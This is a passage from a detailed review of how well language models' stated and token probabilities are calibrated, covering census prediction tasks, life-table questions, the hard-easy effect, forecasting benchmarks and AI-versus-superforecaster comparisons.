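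Cruz and colleagues conclude more broadly that tuning worsens the calibration of multiple-choice answers but improves that of stated numbers. The published figures support the claim about stated numbers less consistently than the one about multiple-choice answers. On incomes, the average ECE of stated numbers was the same before and after tuning, and tuning lowered it in only four of the eight pairs. On the employment task, tuning cut the average from 0.13 to 0.08. The safer conclusion is that a tuned model's stated number is usually better calibrated than the probability it assigns to its chosen letter.

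With the numeric prompt, each model used only a few values, so many people got the same probability, and AUROC dropped slightly on four of the five tasks. The bunching found on exam questions also appears when the outcome is uncertain, though here the numbers are not all near the top of the scale.

Good calibration on one task was also a poor guide to the next. These are the ECEs of stated numbers from two tuned models:

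| Task | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Employment | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Change of address | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Llama's low error on changes of address isn't a sign of skill, because its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance, and its Brier score of 0.20 matched that of a constant forecast at the base rate.

A model can also be calibrated differently for different groups. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people a probability of high income that was on average 17 points lower than the one it gave Asian people with the same actual chance. For the tuned Yi 34B, the difference was 13 points. Most of the other models showed no such gap. Using a single cutoff with either Mixtral or Yi would hold the two groups to different standards.

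### Later models on similar records

The closest repeat is *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the same software on 31 datasets, including all five census tasks, with up to 1,000 people or cases from each. Their strongest model, GPT-4o, had an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.17 on incomes. GPT-4o's average ECE on the five census tasks was 0.22, so a stronger model did not eliminate the miscalibration. These ECEs all come from token probabilities. The researchers also asked for stated confidence, but they used it to predict which tasks a model would do well on and did not report its calibration.

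A model's probabilities for a task were often too high for everyone or too low for everyone, whereas the overconfidence in the earlier study meant probabilities that were too extreme at both ends. The model had ranked the cases reasonably well but was wrong about how common the outcome was. An agent with this fault might rank suppliers in roughly the right order of suspicion and still give them all fraud probabilities several times too high. Ren and colleagues present this as evidence against the usual account of overconfidence, but the two can occur together. A model whose probabilities are all too high is overconfident whenever it answers "yes" and underconfident whenever it answers "no".

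ECE figures are not very stable between studies. GPT-4o mini's ECE on the employment task was 0.28 in the 2024 study and 0.42 in the repeat, while on changes of address it fell from 0.26 to 0.14. Chance variation in a sample of 1,000 would account for only a few hundredths, so details of the prompt probably matter a great deal.

In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that people in an older census collection earned over $50,000. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.80 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of 0.86, about the same as the best models of 2024. On loan defaults, their AUROCs were only 0.61 and 0.54. The test samples contained equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so we can't tell from these results whether the models' probabilities fit the real population. When predicting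 from doctors' notes whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days, GPT-4.1-mini often gave different patients the same two probabilities, 0.35 and 0.65, which are again round numbers, but moderate ones.

Newer models do much better at estimating frequencies when the prompt contains comparable frequencies. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), researchers withheld one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked models to estimate it from the other agents' success rates and descriptions. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically within about 2 to 4 percentage points of the truth. This is easier than judging one person, because the prompt supplies the scale that the models in the 2025 study often got wrong. The result suggests that a company should give its agent any record of how often past suspicions proved correct.

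Researchers can't repeat the full census experiment on many current models because it requires token probabilities. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI's are the only proprietary models that return them, so users of other proprietary models have only the confidence number the model states.

### How life tables give the true probability

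Census records show whether a group of probabilities was right on average, but they don't give the right probability for each person. For questions about lifespan, we can get closer to that probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a set of 808 questions that state a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and then gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

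The researchers didn't have to wait for anyone to die, because the US Social Security Administration publishes life tables. For each age $i$, a table gives the chance $q_i$ that a person who reaches that age will die before the next birthday. Someone now aged $a$ dies at age $i$ only by first surviving every age in between, which has the probability

$$S_i = (1-q_a)(1-q_{a+1})\cdots(1-q_{i-1})$$

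If the model guesses age $k$ and the permitted error is $r$ years, the chance that it is right is

$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman has reached 80 and that the chances of dying at 80, 81 and 82 are 5, 6 and 7 percent. A model that guesses 81, within one year, is right if she dies at any of those ages. The probability is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.06 + 0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.07 \approx 0.17$$

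If the model's stated confidence is 40 percent, it is 23 points too high for this question. None of the other tests described so far can measure the error in confidence on a single answer.

The design also separates knowledge from confidence. Each question has a best possible guess, and always choosing it would give an average score of 56.8 percent, the highest anyone could expect. Ten of the eleven models scored between 53 and 55 percent, so they chose ages nearly as well as possible, but their stated confidence differed far more than their scores.

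| Model | Average chance of being right | Average stated confidence | ECE | Multiples of five | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 53% | 0.025 | 18% | 0.09 |
| OpenAI o3 | 54% | 54% | 0.029 | 70% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 57% | 0.031 | 29% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 0.040 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 50% | 0.063 | 99% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 60% | 0.085 | 100% | 0.60 |
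| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 64% | 0.098 | 49% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 64% | 0.124 | 100% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 60% | 0.142 | 100% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 72% | 0.185 | 99% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53% | 80% | 0.267 | 100% | 1.00 |

Michael and colleagues class the first five as reasoning models and the other six as chat models. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

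### Confidence that barely responds to difficulty

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34 percent, but their real chance of being right was about 10 percent. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81 percent and their real chance was 92 percent. The same models were therefore overconfident on the narrow range and underconfident on the wide one. A test made up only of 20-year questions would have shown only the underconfidence.

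The last column of the table shows how strongly each model has this problem. The researchers defined the difficulty $d$ of a question as 1 minus the best possible chance of being right, and measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model that guesses nearly as well as possible has a chance of about $1-d$ of being right, so if it states the confidence $c$, then

$$\text{overconfidence} \approx c - (1-d) = c + d - 1$$

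The slope is 0 if $c$ falls by one point for every point of difficulty, because overconfidence then doesn't change, and 1 if $c$ never changes. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80 percent confidence on average regardless of difficulty, so its slope was 1.00. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

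This comparison doesn't prove that reasoning was responsible. The chat models include older and smaller ones, and the prompt asked every model to write some reasoning before answering. Experiments on the same question in forecasting give conflicting results.

The same two groups also differed in how often they rounded, but rounding explains little of the error. On average, 61 percent of the reasoning models' stated confidences were multiples of five, compared with 91 percent for the chat models. About a fifth of the whole numbers from 0 to 100 are multiples of five, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 18 percent, showed no preference for them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90 percent of the time but had an ECE of only 0.040, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded about half as often and had an ECE more than twice as large.

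How often a model gives multiples of five also depends on the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 74 percent of true-or-false trivia questions, and DeepSeek-R1 on 68 percent. A model that gives precise numbers on lifespans therefore won't necessarily do so elsewhere.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have long known that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the 11 models five conventional sets of questions. These are the averages over all the models, worked out from the published results for each one:

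| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| HaluEval, supplied answers that may be false | 69% | 52% |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LifeEval | 61% | 53% |
| SciQ, science questions | 91% | 96% |
| SAT reading questions | 82% | 94% |

The paper's headline figures are 88 percent average confidence and 79 percent accuracy. Weighting its detailed results by the number of questions gives about 81 and 72 percent, which is the same 9-point gap. Both pairs of figures depend on the mix of questions as well as on the models. Four in ten questions came from BoolQ, where the models were overconfident, and a test with more reading questions would have produced a smaller gap or none.

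HaluEval resembles the task an agent faces when it judges someone else's suspicion. Each model received a prewritten answer that the prompt labeled as the model's own, and had to state the probability that it was correct. Just under half of the answers were false, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average probability of 96 percent across the full set. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54 percent and had an ECE of only 0.02. Other experiments have found that models trust text more when it is labeled as their own, which may have contributed to Claude's result.

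Some of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact rather than a mental bias. A calibrated forecaster might answer 200 questions with 75 percent confidence each time. The forecaster's real chance of being right is 60 percent on 100 of the questions and 90 percent on the other 100, but the forecaster can't tell which are which. Overall, 150 answers are right, so the confidence is accurate. A researcher who sorts the questions by how many were answered correctly will still find 15 points of overconfidence on the hard ones and 15 points of underconfidence on the easy ones.

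In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue that researchers paid too little attention to effects of this sort. One is simple regression: scores that are unusually low partly reflect bad luck, and confidence has no reason to follow luck. Another occurs at the ends of the scale, since nobody can be overconfident on a test where every answer is right. They also point to a dependency in the arithmetic. Overconfidence is confidence $C$ minus accuracy $A$, so accuracy appears on both sides of the comparison:

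$$\text{Cov}(C-A,\,A) = \text{Cov}(C,A) - \text{Var}(A)$$

Overconfidence rises as accuracy falls, unless confidence rises by at least one point for each point of accuracy. Anything that weakens the link between confidence and accuracy produces this pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle concludes from a mathematical derivation that judges of every type will show the effect in almost all realistic situations.

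That criticism applies fully to the comparison between the six sets of questions, but LifeEval avoids much of it. The prompt shows how hard each question is, because it states whether the answer has to be right within one year or within 20. Luck doesn't affect the scores, which are exact probabilities from the life table. Random error in the stated confidence would mostly average out, except near the ends of the scale. A slope close to 1 therefore means that a model is not using information in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had slopes below 0.1, so the effect isn't inevitable on this task.

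### Memorized tables and short descriptions

The best results on LifeEval may depend partly on memory, because the life tables are public and models may have seen them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning that accompanied each answer and look for signs of specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in 71 percent of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 50 percent of those from o3, and 35 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These four models also rounded least, which suggests that they calculated some of their precise numbers from remembered figures.

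When the researchers kept only answers without any such evidence, the hard-easy effect remained, and the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. But this left only 35 to 45 questions each for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test case because 692 of its answers remained, with an ECE of 0.037. A model can also use a table without mentioning it, so the check can't rule out memory completely.

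A model can legitimately be calibrated about lifespans by knowing the table, as an actuary might be, but this won't help it on questions for which no such table exists. The "true" probabilities are also slightly artificial, because the table combines the death rates of a single year, 2022. Someone aged 25 today will face the death rates of future decades, so a model that allowed for medical progress would score worse.

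*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) made memorization much harder by using 178 computed statistics, few of which are likely to appear in any text. Most were for randomly chosen combinations of conditions, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o4-mini, gave a probability distribution for each statistic. Their estimates were typically about as accurate as the average of five randomly chosen members of the group. The distributions were too narrow for company finances and health, a form of overconfidence, but too wide for salaries. Wider distributions reliably came with larger errors only on the health questions. Changing the instructions or the amount of reasoning made no important difference.

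All of these tests also give the model much cleaner evidence than an agent would find in a company's accounts. The census descriptions contain ten facts in a fixed format, and the LifeEval questions contain two. Researchers chose the facts, knew they were relevant, and told the model which population the person came from. An agent with thousands of invoices has to decide which ones matter, whether any are missing, and which group of suppliers to compare a given supplier with. Some of the documents may also have been falsified.

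## Forecasts of world events

Forecasts of world events are the best-tested open-ended judgments that language models make. When a model states its probability, the evidence is usually mixed and nobody knows the answer. After a question's deadline passes, the outcome is known, which seldom happens with a suspicion of fraud. If the deadline falls after the model's training data ends, the model can't have memorized the outcome.

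Many of the questions come from Kalshi and other prediction markets. A contract on such a market might pay one dollar if a bill passes by March. A price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70 percent, which researchers can compare with a model's estimate.

In the main studies, single models that answer once, without looking anything up, are usually overconfident. But a system that averaged ten forecasts, each based on a news search, was underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50 percent. Averaging explains at least part of the difference, and access to news may explain some of the rest.

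### KalshiBench and its 34 percent

KalshiBench is a benchmark of the 300 Kalshi questions that Nel put to five models in December 2025. The questions cover sports, politics, entertainment, companies and other subjects, and all of them closed in October or November 2025. The published ECEs range from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Nel claims that GPT-5.2 was only 34 percent accurate when it was about 96 percent confident.

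The 34 percent is the share of "yes" outcomes, because GPT-5.2 was evidently stating confidence in its own answer, not in "yes". The paper's totals support this reading. Multiplying each confidence group's "accuracy" by its size and adding the results gives 121, which is the number of questions that came out "yes", whereas the model gave 196 right answers. This reading is an inference from the published tables, and Nel does not report it.

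A separate table of average confidence avoids the problem. It lists Claude's average as 73.8 percent, although Claude's stated numbers average about 44. The two figures agree only if Nel converted numbers below 50 into confidence in "no" for this table. After that conversion, how a model understood the prompt hardly matters, because under either reading the number is its confidence in its own answer.

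| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Moonshot's Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 82% | 66% | 32% |

On these figures, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen were still clearly overconfident, with average confidence 9 to 16 points above accuracy. Claude's gap was between 4 and 5 points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 300.

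Nel reports a Brier score of 0.433 for GPT-5.2, far worse than the 0.24 that a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate of 40 percent, and concludes that only Claude beat this constant forecast. If every number is instead the model's confidence in its own answer, the published averages imply scores of about 0.22 for Claude and DeepSeek, 0.23 for Kimi, 0.25 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Qwen. DeepSeek probably beat the constant forecast too, and Kimi may have, but none of the five beat it by much.

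Nel also concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, because GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE, but that ranking depends on the misread numbers. The three models that the paper describes as reasoning models do have the largest remaining gaps. However, the five models come from five companies and differ in many other ways, and the reasoning models were better calibrated on questions about lifespans. A fairer test is to vary the amount of reasoning within one model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no significant difference in forecasting score between the medium and high settings.

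Stated confidence is much less bunched on forecasts than on exam questions. Claude placed between 16 and 42 forecasts in each tenth of the scale. GPT-5.2 put about a third of its forecasts at 90 or above and spread most of the rest between 50 and 90.

### Poor calibration or too little information?

A poor Brier score can mean that a model's probabilities are miscalibrated or that the model has too little information to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, separated these two causes using 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. They gave six models only the text of each question and asked for a probability. On the questions that closed after June 2025, about half of the total, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast at the base rate scored about 0.216. The larger of the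 two older Qwen models roughly matched the constant forecast (0.210), and the smaller did worse (0.234).

To split up the score, a researcher sorts the forecasts into groups of similar probability. With $p_b$ as the average forecast in group $b$, $y_b$ as the share of its events that happened, and $\bar y$ as the base rate,

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(p_b-y_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(y_b-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

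The first term is called reliability and measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second, resolution, is larger when the groups differ more in how often their events happened. The third is the score of the constant forecast. Li and colleagues publish these figures only for Claude Opus, and for the later questions they are

$$0.012 - 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193$$

A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and observed frequency. Because reliability squares the gaps, it doesn't show whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident. Removing the miscalibration completely would lower the Brier score only to 0.181. The bigger limitation was low resolution, because the model didn't know enough to remove more than 16 percent of the uncertainty that the constant forecast leaves.

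Newer versions did not score better than older ones. Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, and Sonnet 4.6 was no better than Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 should have had an advantage, because the paper dates the end of its training data to January 2026, after hundreds of the supposedly unseen questions had closed.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for probabilities on 1,614 questions from Polymarket and Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. All the questions closed between August 2025 and January 2026. The stated probabilities were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.164 for Qwen3-8B.

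These models also did worse than a constant forecast set at the base rate. The answer was "no" for 83 percent of the questions, so always forecasting 17 percent would have scored 0.141. The best of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.146. Choosing that exact constant requires knowing the base rate in advance, but a forecaster who noticed that dramatic events usually don't happen could have come close to it. The human crowd scored 0.061, though it had the advantage of being able to follow the news while the questions were open.

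### A system that was too timid

In November 2025, researchers at Bridgewater AIA Labs described a system with the opposite error. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built it in three stages:

1. Ten agents, normally running OpenAI's o3, research the question separately. Each decides what to search for, reads the results, searches again if necessary and states a probability.
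2. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten and runs its own searches to resolve them. Its forecast replaces the average only if it rates its confidence in the change as "high".
3. A formula pushes the resulting probability away from 50 percent.

The researchers tested the stages on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated collection of forecasting questions. A single agent's forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the plain average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140. Applying the formula to that average lowered the score to 0.1076.

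The formula works on the odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen. It raises the odds to a fixed power $a$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}, \qquad a = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

Statisticians call this extremizing. It is a special case of Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and can also add another.

| Forecast before | Forecast after |
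|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 98% |

Forecasts below 50 percent move down in the same way, so 30 percent becomes 19 percent. The change helps only if the original forecasts were too close to 50 percent. Suppose the system forecasts 70 percent for each event in a group. Moving those forecasts to 81 percent lowers the average Brier score by about 0.013 if 81 percent of the events happen, but raises it by the same amount if 70 percent happen.

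Alur and colleagues took the value $\sqrt 3$ from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting the correction to their own test questions. Fitting it to a different, older set of questions still improved the score, to 0.1104, which is good evidence that the averages on ForecastBench were too close to 50%. The supervisor's contribution is less clear. It improved the uncorrected score in a separate comparison, but the complete system has the same published score, 0.1076, as the corrected plain average.

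### Why averaging makes forecasts timid

The average of several calibrated forecasts can be underconfident because averaging doesn't combine the separate evidence behind them. Suppose three agents start from 50 percent, and each finds a different piece of independent evidence that triples the odds. Each then states 75 percent, so the average is also 75 percent. An agent with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 27 and state 96 percent.

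Mistakes also pull the average forecast toward the middle when most forecasts are near 0 or 100 percent. If nine agents state 95 percent and a tenth misses the key article and states 50 percent, the average falls to 90.5 percent. An equally large mistake in the other direction is impossible, because no forecast can exceed 100 percent.

There is a general argument too. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be the forecasts, with average $\bar p$. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance between $Y$ and $p_i$ equals the variance of $p_i$. The slope of outcomes against the average forecast is therefore

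$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,\bar p)}{\text{Var}(\bar p)} = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \text{Var}(p_i)}{\text{Var}(\bar p)} \ge 1$$

The inequality holds because averaging cancels some of the variation, unless the forecasts always rise and fall together. A slope above 1 means the average forecast is timid, because when it rises by 10 points, the actual frequency rises by more than 10. For ten equally variable forecasts with pairwise correlations of 0.8, the slope is $1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8)$, or about 1.22.

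This also shows how single forecasts can be overconfident while their average is not. Overconfident forecasts have a slope below 1, and averaging multiplies that slope by the same factor. If single forecasts have a slope of 0.8 and the factor is 1.22, the average has a slope of 0.98 and is almost calibrated. If the agents were less overconfident or disagreed more, the average would be underconfident.

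Alur and colleagues instead think that models hedge toward 50 percent, probably because of RLHF. As evidence, they quote two pieces of o3's reasoning. In one, o3 estimated a better than 99 percent chance that a swimming record would survive, but stated 97 to allow for unlikely surprises. In the other, it first put the chance that a bond index would rise at 62 percent, then lowered it to 60. The first does show hedging, though it worsened the Brier score by only 0.0009. The second is weak evidence, because the index had historically risen in about 61 percent of months, so 60 was a reasonable forecast.

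The researchers do not report how the correction affects single forecasts, so their results can't show whether the model's individual forecasts are underconfident or only their average is. The human forecasts in the same study suggest that averaging, or something close to it, causes much of the underconfidence. For each question, the researchers took the median forecast of about eight superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Moving that median further from 50% also improved it, and the best power was 1.72, almost exactly $\sqrt 3$. RLHF can't explain this underconfidence, because the forecasters were people. The best power for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so the model may also be hedging somewhat.

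Search may also be part of the explanation. The models in KalshiBench had no access to news and faced harder questions than agents that could look up recent developments. On questions about lifespans, models were overconfident when the question was hard and underconfident when it was easy, because their confidence changed too little with difficulty. The same fault would make a model overconfident without search and underconfident with it. Murphy and Alur et al. both compared single forecasts with averages, and forecasts made with and without search, on the same questions. But they report only overall scores for these comparisons, which don't show whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident.

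### A correction that doesn't travel

If forecasts are consistently too timid or too confident, past outcomes can show how much to adjust them. Dai and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to earlier questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied it to later ones from the same platforms. Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.034, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.111 to 0.079.

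On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, however, the same correction made calibration worse. Qwen3-32B's ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.148, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.116 to 0.146. A likely reason is that this version of the correction also shifts all the probabilities up or down to match the base rate of the questions used to fit it. If most events in those questions didn't happen, the correction will push probabilities too low on a platform where more events do happen.

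The researchers' own alternative is a small language model that adjusts the original forecast after reading both it and the question. They trained this model on human forecasts as well as outcomes, and it lowered the ECEs on Kalshi to about 0.06. Reading the question presumably lets it adjust forecasts differently for different kinds of events.

Murphy's system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of statistics. Moving all its forecasts toward or away from 50 percent would have helped one group and hurt the other, so Murphy fitted a correction with a separate shift for each source. The correction made no significant difference to the complete system, which averages five forecasts by their log odds, but it did help a simpler version that made one forecast without any tools. Averaging log odds pulls the result toward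 50 percent less than a plain average does. In the example of nine agents at 95 percent and one at 50, it gives 93.4 percent, while the plain average gives 90.5.

### With and without search

Search had its largest effect on live questions. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on markets that were still open and blocked its access to the market price. By the end of the month, 64 of the markets had closed.

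| Questions | Without search | With search | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 live markets, after closing | 0.361 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| ForecastBench questions from markets | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| ForecastBench, all questions | 0.123 | 0.114 | |

Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by always stating 50 percent, so it must often have been confident of the wrong outcome. Its final correction may have made the score worse, since it pushes a forecast that is on the wrong side of 50 percent even further from the right answer. The model's training data had ended more than a year earlier, and markets that close within days tend to depend on recent news. Sixty-four questions are too few to show that the system forecasts better than the market price, but the effect of search is far larger than the difference between the two.

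Search mattered much less on ForecastBench as a whole. About half of its questions come from data series, such as whether a stock or an economic statistic will be higher on a later date, and news helps little with those. Murphy also found that without search, the system's Brier score on market questions nearly doubled, from about 0.05 to 0.10, while its score on data questions barely changed.

On ForecastBench, agents that chose each search after reading the previous results did better than a version that wrote three queries in advance. This was true with each of two search providers, and with the weaker one, the fixed queries were hardly better than no search. This may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from search.

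In tests on past events, a search can also return the answer. A page dated July 2024 may show a live stock price or a later update. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 percent of their search results revealed later information, too few to change their scores noticeably. But when they tried an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, which seemed to beat all the others, they found that 17 percent of its searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57 percent of the questions. The live test avoided this problem because the outcomes did not yet exist.

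A harder test used 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from a busy prediction market, each at five different dates. The system was less accurate than the market price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not yet reflect.

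### Likely parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading entry, from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary ranking that covers only data questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

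"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The $p$-value for Cassi was 0.41, so a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would often look at least this far behind by chance. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries the values were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a real human lead more plausible. Parity did arrive earlier than projected. In January, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, had extrapolated the trend to reach parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

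The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients and so has a stake in the answer. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) makes three main objections:

- **The human forecasts are old.** They date from July 2024. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.
- **The superforecasters worked under poor conditions.** They forecast largely alone and updated little, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work.
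- **The systems may be copying the market.** ForecastBench supplies market prices for some questions, and an earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen.

The institute acknowledges the first problem and says that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Murphy's results support the third. On 200 market questions from late 2025, the entries from Cassi, xAI and two others did not significantly beat the market price. Murphy's own system did, so such systems can do more than copy the market. Cassi has changed its system since then, so these results may understate how well its current version performs.

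Newer human forecasts address part of the first objection. Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI systems and its professional forecasters on current questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment had cited earlier Metaculus results in which the professionals won "by a large margin", which is no longer true. However, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual forecasters are still human.

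Bots also did well in an open Metaculus tournament where they compete with people. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Unless its design changes, the new round will address the objection about old forecasts but not the one about people working alone.

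### Single models and pipelines

Most of the systems near human level are pipelines in which one or more models search, make several forecasts and combine them. KalshiBench and the Polymarket study tested much simpler setups.

| System | Search | How it combines forecasts | Uses market price | Final correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in KalshiBench and the Polymarket study | No | One forecast | No | No |
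| xAI's Grok 4.20 entry | Yes | Averages eight | Yes | None described |
| Cassi's entry | Yes | A model weighs forecasts from o3 and GPT-5 | Yes | No |
| AIA Forecaster | Yes | Averages ten, then a supervisor | In some tests | Fixed push outward |
| Murphy's system | Yes | Averages the log odds of five | Yes | Fitted to each source |

The descriptions of the xAI and Cassi entries date from January 2026, and Cassi has since refined its system. When a forecast differs greatly from the market price, Cassi has a model review it, which improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it doesn't correct its forecasts for calibration because current models' forecasts are already broadly calibrated. This is the company's own judgment, and it concerns a system that combines forecasts, so it doesn't contradict Dai and colleagues' finding of overconfidence in single forecasts.

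Adding more forecasts to the average helps only up to a point. In the AIA Forecaster, most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts, and using more than ten made little difference. The quality of the forecasters also matters. In the Metaculus contest, the ten best bots together nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. The Claude models in the Polymarket study made very similar errors on the later questions, so averaging their forecasts would probably help little.

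ForecastBench ranks systems by Brier score, which depends on both calibration and knowledge. A system could therefore match superforecasters by finding more information, even if it were less well calibrated.

An agent that reads a company's accounts and writes "90 percent" once resembles the models in KalshiBench because nobody has averaged or corrected its forecast, but it resembles the pipelines because it can look for evidence. The forecasting results therefore don't show whether the company should read the 90 as 75 or as 95. They do suggest running the agent several times, since a single run can miss a decisive document, and interpreting the average differently from the result of any one run. To choose a correction, the company would need settled cases of its own, because even between two prediction markets, a correction that worked on one made the forecasts worse on the other.

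## Diagnosis when clinical information is missing

An agent should be less sure of its conclusion when it hasn't seen a decisive document. Researchers can test this directly with medical cases where they know the diagnosis, by hiding part of the patient's file and asking the model again. If hiding a scan makes the model less accurate, its stated confidence should fall by about as much as its accuracy. In the available studies, confidence usually does fall on average, but the change for an individual patient is only loosely related to how much evidence was hidden.

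The results depend on the kind of case. Exam writers give each question a single answer and normally include the clue needed to reach it, whereas a real patient's record contains only what the staff happened to measure and write down.

### Right and wrong answers on medical exams

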